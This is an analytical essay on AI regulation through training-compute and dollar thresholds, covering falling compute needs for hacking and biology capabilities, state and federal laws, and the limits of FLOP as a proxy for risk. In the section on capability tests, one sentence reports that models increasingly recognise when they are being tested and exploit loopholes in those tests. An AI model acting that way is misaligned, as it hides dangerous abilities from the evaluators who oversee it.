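CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which Epoch AI speculatively estimates took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, a model that matched GPT-5 eight months later would need about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 10-fold a year it would need 1.4 × 10^25, and at 20-fold 9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. A reliable compute figure for V4 Pro would help to choose between these rates, but the result would be an average over five subjects, only one of which was hacking.

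Moonshot may have kept up partly by using more compute. It describes K3.1 Pro as a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, about three times the size of Kimi K2.5, which took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the company trained K3.1 Pro on as much text and kept the same share of parameters active, the training would have taken about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. In that case, the open-weight model with the newest hacking skills would be above the European threshold, and the law would still cover its developer.

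Comparing the hacking lag with the general lag gives another rough estimate. If the same open model used the same fraction of the leader's compute in both comparisons, the logarithm of the rate at which required compute falls is inversely proportional to the lag. With a general rate of 10 times a year, CAISI's lags of 6 months overall and 4 in hacking imply that the compute needed for hacking falls about 32-fold a year. Epoch AI's lags of 4 months in general and about 6.5 in hacking imply about 4-fold. A capability that first appears at 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need less than 10^25 after 1.1 years at the faster rate and 2.8 at the slower one. Neither rate is a measurement. Because they fall on opposite sides of the general rate, the available lags don't show whether a regulator should adjust that rate up or down.

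### Biology

There is much less evidence on biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. That indicates when the leading models became worrying, but not how much compute a later developer would need to match them.

Tests of scientific knowledge suggest that open-weight models are close behind closed ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. The difference was larger on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. But GPQA-Diamond is a poor measure of which recent model is ahead, because they all score above 90%, and none of its questions involves doing an experiment. CAISI's own biology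 test doesn't make up for these limits, because it checks whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct.

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) comes closer to laboratory work, with questions about practical problems in virus experiments. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. A regulator might conclude that any model with such a score gives a novice expert help.

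A randomised trial gives a strong reason not to read test scores that way. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the steps of rebuilding a virus. Some could use AI models and the others could use only the internet. The main measure was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6% of the internet group (about five) did.

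The trial had too few successes to rule out a useful effect. When the individual tasks were pooled, the AI group was an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. The trial concerns the starting point, F0, because a model that passes the test may not yet have the dangerous ability. It doesn't measure how fast the necessary compute falls once some model does have it.

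Biology also has narrow models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. The 2023 US executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on such data, a thousandth of its general threshold. The lower threshold amounts to an official guess that specialised data greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of danger.

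Developers soon passed that line. The protein model ESM3 took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter DNA model, trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, so the model was more than twenty times over the line while lacking much of the data that would make it dangerous. A smaller model trained on those genomes could have stayed below the line.

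If a dangerous ability first appeared at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the 10^23 FLOP threshold would cover it for 2.7 years when the compute it requires falls 3-fold each year, and for 1.3 years when it falls 10-fold. But those rates come from language models, and nobody has shown that they apply to models of DNA or proteins.

### What a measurement would need

No published study appears to have measured a compute half-life for a dangerous capability. Researchers have so far tested the wrong models for this. AISI and CAISI test the most capable open models because they want to know how soon dangerous capabilities will spread. Calculating a half-life requires finding the model that reaches a given capability level with the least training compute, which may be a small model that nobody expected to be among the best.

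The quickest way to measure this would probably be to repeat MIRI's method with hacking scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, and Epoch AI already keeps a database of training compute. But both kinds of data are sparse where they matter. According to a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, and Epoch AI tests fewer small models because it prioritizes leading ones.

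AISI could do better, because it has tested models' hacking ability since 2023 with private tasks that developers can't easily train for. It would need to test small models from each year alongside the leading ones, with the same software and token budgets and with refusals removed. Developers would have to supply their training compute, in confidence if necessary. Testing a few model families, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, would also give the slope k for hacking. The tests should cover at least two years, so that existing differences between companies have little effect on the measured rate.

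The same design is much harder for biology, where the outcome that matters is what people can do in a laboratory. A trial needs over 400 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%. A study of how much models' help varies with training compute would need a group of that size for every model it compared.

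## Thresholds set in dollars compared with thresholds set in FLOP

Several laws that single out models by training compute also set a monetary threshold, based on either training cost or the developer's revenue. A dollar figure is easier for legislators to picture than 10^26 operations, and it exempts small firms. But a training-cost threshold loses coverage of a given capability faster than a FLOP threshold, because the price of compute falls as well as the amount needed.

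### Two rates multiplied together

The cost of the compute for a training run is the number of FLOP multiplied by the price of each one. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of *a* each year, and the computation a dollar buys rises by a factor of *h*, the cost after *t* years is

C(t) = C0 / (*a* × *h*)^t

The half-life formula then applies with *a* × *h* in place of *a*, so the cost falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln(*a* × *h*) years.

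Older estimates put *h* between 1.3 and 1.4. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, gave the lower figure, and the doubling time of 2.1 years that Heim and Koessler cite works out to 1.39. In a newer analysis, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid. Performance per dollar rose 49% a year after inflation, an *h* of 1.49, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. The middle of the older estimates, 1.35, is slightly below that interval.

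| Fall in compute per year (*a*) | Months to 10 times less compute | Months to 10 times less cost, *h* = 1.35 | Months to 10 times less cost, *h* = 1.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.2 | 19.8 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 8.1 |

At *a* = 3 and *h* = 1.35, the dollar cost of a capability falls tenfold in about 1.65 years, while the FLOP it requires takes 2.1 years to fall as much. At *a* = 20, cheaper hardware shortens the time by less than a month, and estimates of the compute a capability first required are rarely precise enough for that to matter. The choice between dollars and FLOP therefore noticeably affects coverage only if the slower estimates of algorithmic progress are right.

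Hardware also improves in jumps. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At *a* = 3, a tenfold fall in cost takes 2 years at the slow pace and 1.3 years at the fast one. The figures may also understate *h* for legal purposes. Epoch AI weights each operation by its precision (the number of bits the chip uses for each number), while American laws count every operation equally. A developer that switches to lower precision can therefore perform more countable operations for the same money.

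A fixed dollar threshold works like a FLOP threshold that rises by a factor of *h* every year. At Heim and Koessler's rental estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024. If *h* is 1.35, the same sum buys about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2027.

### Sparing ordinary models

Dollar thresholds are attractive for avoiding over-inclusion because that equivalent FLOP figure rises. A run of 10^26 FLOP that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost $7 million by about 2032 at *h* = 1.35, and by about 2030 at 1.49. By then a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover firms with modest budgets training unremarkable models. A firm that spends $20 million on a model would stay below a $100 million threshold, however cheap chips become.

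A dollar threshold only partly prevents growth in training compute from pushing more runs over it, because most of that growth comes from bigger budgets. If the compute in notable runs grows fourfold a year and hardware accounts for a factor of 1.35, spending grows about threefold. Hardware then explains only about a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and the other four-fifths comes from spending, which a dollar threshold does not offset. A dollar threshold does protect developers whose budgets stay the same, such as universities and small companies. But these developers also benefit most from falling training costs, so some will eventually be able to reproduce an old and dangerous capability below the threshold.

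### Thresholds on the cost of a model

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined both kinds of threshold. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), the bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. For a fine-tuned version of a covered model, the thresholds were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

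A model had to cross both thresholds to be covered, so a capability would have lost coverage once models could reach it below either one. Suppose a capability first appeared at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have cost $350 million at Heim and Koessler's price. At *a* = 3 and *h* = 1.35, the compute needed falls below 10^26 after about 18 months, but the cost falls below $100 million after about 11. The bill would have stopped covering this capability seven months earlier than a law with only the FLOP threshold.

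The bill also let a state agency change the compute thresholds from 2027, but the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation. This would have made the agency's power nearly useless for restoring lost coverage. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 in 2027, a run of that size would have cost about $3 million at *h* = 1.35, so the bill would still have excluded it. A regulator who wants to keep a capability covered has to be able to lower both thresholds.

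New York's RAISE Act began with a similar design. Gluck (2025), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, lists the terms of the version the legislature passed in June 2025. A frontier model had to take more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, unless it fell under the act's $5 million clause for distilled models. The act's duties applied only to developers that had trained at least one such model and spent over $100 million in total on training them. The law firm Cooley, in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), describes the developer test as more than $5 million on a single model and more than $100 million overall.

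On either description, the $100 million total weakened the clause on distillation. A company that spent $6 million distilling a competitor's leading model would have had a covered model but no duties, because it would have needed about seventeen such models to reach the total. In practice, the clause would have covered the smaller models of companies that the law already covered, and missed a small company whose only product was a distilled copy of another company's model.

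### Thresholds on the developer's revenue

New York then dropped training costs from its thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the first version of the act placed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring the act close to California's SB 53. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the first version, including the distillation clause. It places the main duties on a "large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

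California's SB 53 has the same revenue figure (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), as does the bill text of Illinois's SB0315 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill in July 2026, and many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines revenue with spending on AI development in its coverage threshold. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 23 July and still in committee in September. Scott Franklin, one of its backers, said in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that linking coverage to research and development spending would spare smaller companies.

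| Law or bill | Test in money | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Compute for one model over $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Compute for one model over $100 million, or over $5 million if distilled; developer's total over $100 million | Repealed in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | Developer's yearly revenue over $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
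| California SB 53 | Developer's yearly revenue over $500 million | Signed in September 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer's yearly revenue over $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over three years, revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over three years, revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | In committee |

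A company's revenue depends on its customers, so it doesn't fall when training becomes more efficient. A company with $5 billion in sales stays above a $500 million threshold whether its next model takes 10^26 FLOP to train or 10^24. A revenue threshold alone would therefore cover the largest developers indefinitely, including for their small models.

Each of these laws first requires a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, then uses revenue to exclude some of the remaining developers. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework for its frontier models, so an efficient model trained with fewer operations isn't covered, even if its developer is one of the richest companies in the industry. More efficient training doesn't weaken the revenue test, but the law as a whole still loses coverage as fast as its FLOP threshold does.

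The revenue test also creates a gap for small followers. A year after the $350 million capability appears, a follower needs about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP at *a* = 3, which costs about $86 million at *h* = 1.35. A start-up with little revenue could pay for that with investors' money. Under SB 53 it would still have to publish a basic transparency report and notify the state of critical safety incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or have to disclose its catastrophic risk assessments. At *a* = 20 the follower needs only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and about $13 million, and the law doesn't apply to it.

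California's legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53's findings, which state that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. The law also directs the Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. But the stated aim of the revenue tier is to cover "well-resourced" developers, which suggests that updates would not extend it to small developers behind the frontier.

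The FRONTIER Act's spending test catches some companies that a revenue test of $500 million misses, since a laboratory can spend billions before it sells much. But the spending test still requires $50 million of revenue over three years, so a laboratory with several billion dollars from investors and no product would avoid the upper tiers. More seriously, the bill lets the responsible official raise its thresholds but never lower them. The official must consider advances in both algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise a compute threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, which the bill does not allow.

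If Congress passed the bill, its thresholds could also displace the state ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that a clause barring states from imposing new duties in this area targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

### What counts as the cost

Companies report revenue in their accounts, but training cost depends heavily on how an accountant treats the chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 a dollar bought about 9 × 10^10 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Completing 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at the chips' full rated speed would therefore take about $130 million of chips. The model's training cost is above $100 million if the developer charges the whole purchase to it, but about $9 million if the developer spreads the price over four years of use. Real training runs are slower than the rated speed, which raises both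 figures but leaves their ratio at about 15 to 1.

SB 1047 avoided this choice by valuing the compute at the average market price of cloud computing when training began, whatever the developer actually paid. The first version of the RAISE Act used published cloud prices in much the same way, according to *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill. Using market prices treats a company that owns its chips the same as one that rents them, and it avoids arguments over private discounts. In both cases the developer assessed the cost, and the assessment had to be reasonable.

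When a dollar threshold uses market prices, coverage also depends on when a run begins. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would have cost $105 million, and SB 1047 would have covered it. An identical run begun a year later, with *h* at 1.35, would have cost $78 million and would not have been covered.

It is also unclear how well measured values of *h* describe cloud prices. Epoch AI uses the purchase prices of chips, and the series in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. An older Epoch AI series included servers and the links between chips, but still used purchase prices. A rental price covers all of these costs plus the cloud company's profit, which can rise during a chip shortage even while the chips improve. Custom chips complicate the comparison further. Google's TPU v6e appears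 to give about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners and leaves out the profit an outside customer would have to cover.

Whether a dollar threshold should count staff and failed experiments depends on what it is meant to measure. SB 1047 counted only the cost of the compute used to train the model. That is simpler to calculate, but it greatly understates the resources behind a leading model. For a follower that already knows which methods work, it may come close to the full cost. The FRONTIER Act counts everything a company spends on AI development, including security and evaluation, whether its accounts treat the money as an expense or an investment. This would include failed runs and research salaries, and the four-year write-off would not matter. A company that uses the same data centres to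 train models and to serve customers would still have to divide their cost between the two uses.

Inflation has a small effect. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar amounts with consumer prices each year, which would have slightly sped up the loss of coverage. Epoch AI's figure for *h* is 1.49 when adjusted for inflation and 1.45 when not. At *a* = 3, a threshold that rises with inflation therefore stops covering a tenfold-cheaper capability about ten days sooner than one that stays at the same dollar amount.

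### The price of using a capability

*The Price of Progress* reports a 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in the price customers pay to run a finished model. This is easy to confuse with the fall in training cost because *a* × *h* gives a similar range for that, 4- to 30-fold a year. The price of running a model includes the seller's profit and depends on how many tokens the model writes and how much computation each one takes.

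Training cost and the price of use can move in opposite directions. The newer Qwen model in MIRI's comparison was much cheaper to train than the older one but cost more to run. When a company distills one of its own models into another, it spends slightly more on training in total, but its customers get similar answers from a model that is much cheaper to use.

A regulator therefore can't use the fall in usage prices to decide how quickly to lower a training threshold. Usage prices are more useful for judging who can afford to misuse a capability once a suitable model exists.

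## How well training FLOP predicts capability and risk

Thresholds in FLOP and thresholds in training dollars both assume that a model with more training compute is more capable. This assumption can be read in three ways. The first is that a developer who repeats the same training recipe with more compute gets a better model, and the evidence for this is strong. The second is that compute ranks different companies' models at a given date, for which the evidence is much patchier. The third is that a FLOP figure indicates the same capability from one year to the next, but that relationship clearly changes over time.

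### One recipe at several sizes

The cleanest evidence comes from the three LLaMA families that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used to estimate how capability scales with training compute. In each family, capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a tenfold increase in compute raised it by about 0.39 on average. That is roughly the difference between the original GPT-4 (1.60) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 (1.97).

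tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, used eight Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Their scores gave a rule for how much GPT-4.5, OpenAI's very large model of February 2025, should gain from about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction. The Rosetta Stone scores agree, because GPT-4.5 is 0.49 above GPT-4. It also had two years of better methods behind it, so compute may not deserve all the credit.

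These scores average many tests, but regulators usually worry about particular abilities. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), points out that scaling laws have held up only for predicting the next piece of text. Code generation has followed a predictable curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically, and researchers often fit the curves to fewer than 100 models. Heim and Koessler accept part of this. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although performance recovered in even larger models on some of those tasks. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly, partly because of how tests score them. If only an exact answer counts, a model can get steadily closer to solving a problem while its score stays at zero.

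### Different developers at the same date

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that, across developers, each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP went with a gain of about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The gain on a hard mathematics test was about 17 points, but scores varied much more around the trend. Compute therefore helps predict scores across models from different companies. However, the data mix models from different years and leave out many of the strongest, such as OpenAI's o1, because they lack compute estimates.

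Hooker points out that some small models beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. These comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than they look, because parameters are not FLOP. A small model trained on a lot of text can take as much compute as a larger one trained on little. The small models were also newer. A single FLOP threshold doesn't account for differences in compute needs that are unrelated to skill. Hooker notes that multilingual models need more compute for each additional language, while code models typically need less than general ones.

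GPT-5 is a better test because OpenAI also made the model it outperformed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. Every previous GPT model had taken more than the one before. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the Rosetta Stone scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a gap about as large as a year's progress among leading models.

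Epoch AI attributes this to a shift towards post-training, mostly the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. With the new techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, and a model could now match it with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

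OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques at GPT-4.5's scale. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough good post-training data, while Anthropic was beating it at coding. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

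The size of the reversal depends on GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI hasn't published. A comment in *How to update if pre-training is dead*, an online discussion, estimates it at 100 to 200 times the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to pre-train DeepSeek's R1-0528, or 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. On these estimates, GPT-5 should have scored 0.25 to 0.37 lower than GPT-4.5 if both had used the same training recipe, but it scored 0.56 higher.

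These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, once experiments are included. It also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. Public data aren't enough to confirm that. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Perhaps no later model took more, but more likely companies have disclosed too little for anyone to tell. Epoch AI's database holds over 3,200 systems, but the graphs in *AI Models* show only those with estimates, which depend on what developers publish.

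Models with similar scores still differed widely in training compute in 2026, when Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the compute. Better methods explain only part of that gap, because Grok 4 also used far more compute than GPT-5, which was released a month later.

### Why a number fitted in 2023 misleads later

Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than three times GPT-4's compute, so GPT-4 took at least 1.1 × 10^25. A regulator who used GPT-4 in March 2023 to judge the capability of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have concluded that a run of about that size produces a capability score of about 1.60.

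*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic progress adds around 0.3 to the score each year at fixed compute, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. At that rate, a training run with GPT-4's compute should have scored about 2.45 by January 2026, close to Grok 4's 2.51. Kimi K2.5 fits this estimate well, since it slightly outscored Grok 4 with at most about half of GPT-4's compute.

A tenfold increase in compute is worth about 0.39, which the yearly drift matches in about 1.3 years. A model trained at the European threshold can therefore be as capable as one that needed 10^26 FLOP about 1.3 years earlier. The uncertainty about how capable a model with a given training FLOP is soon becomes as large as the tenfold gap between governments' two thresholds.

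The rate of drift can also change. Hooker argues that a new design can make any threshold irrelevant, just as neural networks made pre-2012 forecasts useless when they took over image recognition. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and capability to be gradual, but the shift to reasoning models was quicker than that. Developers introduced the techniques around September 2024, and eleven months later the most capable GPT model was no longer the one trained with the most compute.

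### Counting a threshold's mistakes

A compute threshold is wrong when it excludes a model above some capability cutoff or covers one below it. The ECI can be used to set this cutoff, and Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI score into expected scores on particular benchmarks. The nine models below have a public compute estimate and a score on either the ECI or the Rosetta Stone scale, which uses the same method with different units. Most of the compute figures for closed models are speculative.

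| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | At least 1.1 × 10^25 | Below Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| o1 | December 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | The lower cutoff |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3 to 6 × 10^26 | Below Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 4 |
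| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | The higher cutoff |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Above Grok 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 3.8 × 10^24 | Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Above Grok 4 |

At the end of January 2026, the two thresholds would have made these mistakes:

| Capability cutoff | Threshold | Capable models missed | Weaker models caught |
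|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's level | 10^25 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's level | 10^26 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 2 |
| Grok 4's level | 10^25 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 6 |
| Grok 4's level | 10^26 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 6 |

With the lower cutoff, the 10^25 FLOP threshold covered both capable models on the list at the end of February 2025, but it missed three of the five new ones over the next eleven months. The 10^26 FLOP threshold missed both early models, so it was too high from the start for that level of capability.

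What counts as a mistake also depends on what the regulator wants to catch. GPT-4 counts as a weaker model here only because the cutoffs come from 2025, and in 2023 it was the kind of model lawmakers had in mind.

An error of a factor of two in the compute estimates could move GPT-5 above 10^26 or Kimi K2.5 above 10^25, but both DeepSeek models would stay below the European threshold. The choice of models is a bigger problem, because the nine are well-known models rather than a random sample. The list omits strong closed models such as o3-mini and Claude Opus 4, whose developers haven't disclosed their training compute. All three models below 10^25 are open-weight. A reply to the launch post for Epoch AI's index suggests that closed developers put much less effort into models trained with so little compute, so adding more closed models might lower the share that the European threshold misses.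 The counts show that both kinds of mistake are common near the thresholds, but don't give error rates for the whole industry.

### Whether compute is good enough for a first filter

Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI developer Cohere when she wrote her essay, mainly objects that a fixed number suits only a stable quantity. Blood alcohol limits and birth-weight thresholds last because the underlying distributions vary little from year to year, but the relationship between compute and performance keeps changing. She also objects that no government explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and that no deployed model met the American threshold in mid-2024.

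Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what the thresholds do. They agree that compute is linked to risk only through prediction error and capability, and that all three links are imperfect. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8^3, or about 0.51, and compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

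That is why they want compute to serve only as a first filter. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, does a full ecological risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most compute. GPT-5 is now an exception, but the European threshold still covered it. That is enough for a first filter, which has to include the leading models but doesn't have to rank them.

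This reply works for models that a threshold catches by mistake, because testing can clear them, but not for models it misses, because nobody is obliged to test those. Hooker likewise warns that risky small models will escape audits by falling below the threshold. Each side is therefore right about one kind of mistake, and the missed models matter more if a single one could do great harm.

Too many false positives can still overwhelm a regulator. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26, with the number growing faster each year. For that many models, a regulator would need a second filter after the compute threshold to decide whose test results to read first.

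Hooker would instead audit the top 5 to 10% of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures of risk, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* similarly recommends thresholds that change over time. This would keep audits focused on the strongest current models. But someone would have to score every finished model to know which ones to audit. A percentile also depends on how many models developers release. If 1,000 models come out in a year, the top 5% is 50 models, but another 1,000 minor variants of weak models would raise that to 100 without any increase in danger. And like a threshold tied to the largest model, a percentile stops covering an old capability as the field advances, even if that capability remains dangerous.

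Hooker's case for a clearer definition of FLOP is easier to accept. She wants rules on how to count compute in models that use only some of their parameters at a time, and in systems that combine several separately trained models. She also shows how developers could avoid the lower threshold for a special category of model. Under the 2023 executive order, a developer could keep biological data just under half of its training data and face the general threshold of 10^26 operations instead of the biological one of 10^23.

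*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned from Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes after vetoing SB 1047, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary." The report advises lawmakers to allow for replacing the metric as well as the number. That is sound advice given the past three years, because a legislature that can change only the number cannot fix the rule if compute stops predicting the abilities it cares about.

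### From capability to harm

A model's risk depends on its safeguards as well as its capability. Hooker gives the example of two models with the same FLOP count, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them the same, although the difference in safety may not last once the parameters are public.

Access to a model matters as much. A company may keep a model for its own staff, sell it through a service that monitors for misuse, or publish the parameters for anyone to copy. Training compute is the same in all three cases, but the number of people who could misuse the model differs greatly. Features that add little to training FLOP may also increase risk. Hooker notes that a model that can search for current information may pose greater biological and cyber risks, and that a user can paste sensitive biological data into a model that accepts very long inputs.

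How much damage follows then depends on factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler list the number and skill of people who want to cause harm, society's ability to cope, and whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps whoever acts first, so it might do much less damage where companies patch quickly. They also note that better models are often more accurate and harder to trick, which reduces accidents, but that nobody has the data to tell whether this outweighs the added danger from wider use and misuse.

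Capability tests, which are supposed to correct for the crudeness of compute, can err in both directions. They may overstate the help a novice would get, as the laboratory trial suggested. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. This weakens both Heim and Koessler's second stage and Hooker's index.

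For harms that grow with use, such as errors or bias that affect millions of people, the number of users may predict risk better than FLOP. The EU's Digital Services Act sets its strictest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Heim and Koessler suggest combining user numbers with compute to catch the most widely used models. But developers don't know user numbers until after release, and those numbers wouldn't reveal a single attacker with a capable model.

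## How the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds have aged

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. On 9 December, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed on an AI Act with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Enough models have come out since then to check how well each threshold has held up.

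### Where the numbers came from

The strongest model at the time was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Epoch AI estimates from the hardware and the length of the run that training it took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but rates the estimate as low-precision. The European threshold is about half of that, so it covered GPT-4. The American threshold is nearly five times GPT-4's compute, more than any model was then publicly known to have used.

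GPT-4 was also an unusual model to calibrate against, because the frontier looked much steadier in 2023 than it has been since. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year, while the next-longest leader, OpenAI's o1, led for a little over three months.

Officials gave little reasoning for either number, as Hooker complained. The order's 10^26 threshold was to apply only until the Department of Commerce defined its own technical conditions. The Commission says that its fixed 10^25 threshold captures models as capable as the most advanced ones, but that standard rises every few months.

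Heim and Koessler explain that companies above the American threshold had to tell the government about current and planned training runs, report how they protected the model's parameters, and share the results of their safety tests. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that set the threshold. About a month later, xAI released Grok 3, the first model above 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). No publicly known model had crossed the order's general threshold before the revocation, although xAI was probably training Grok 3 while the reporting duty still applied.

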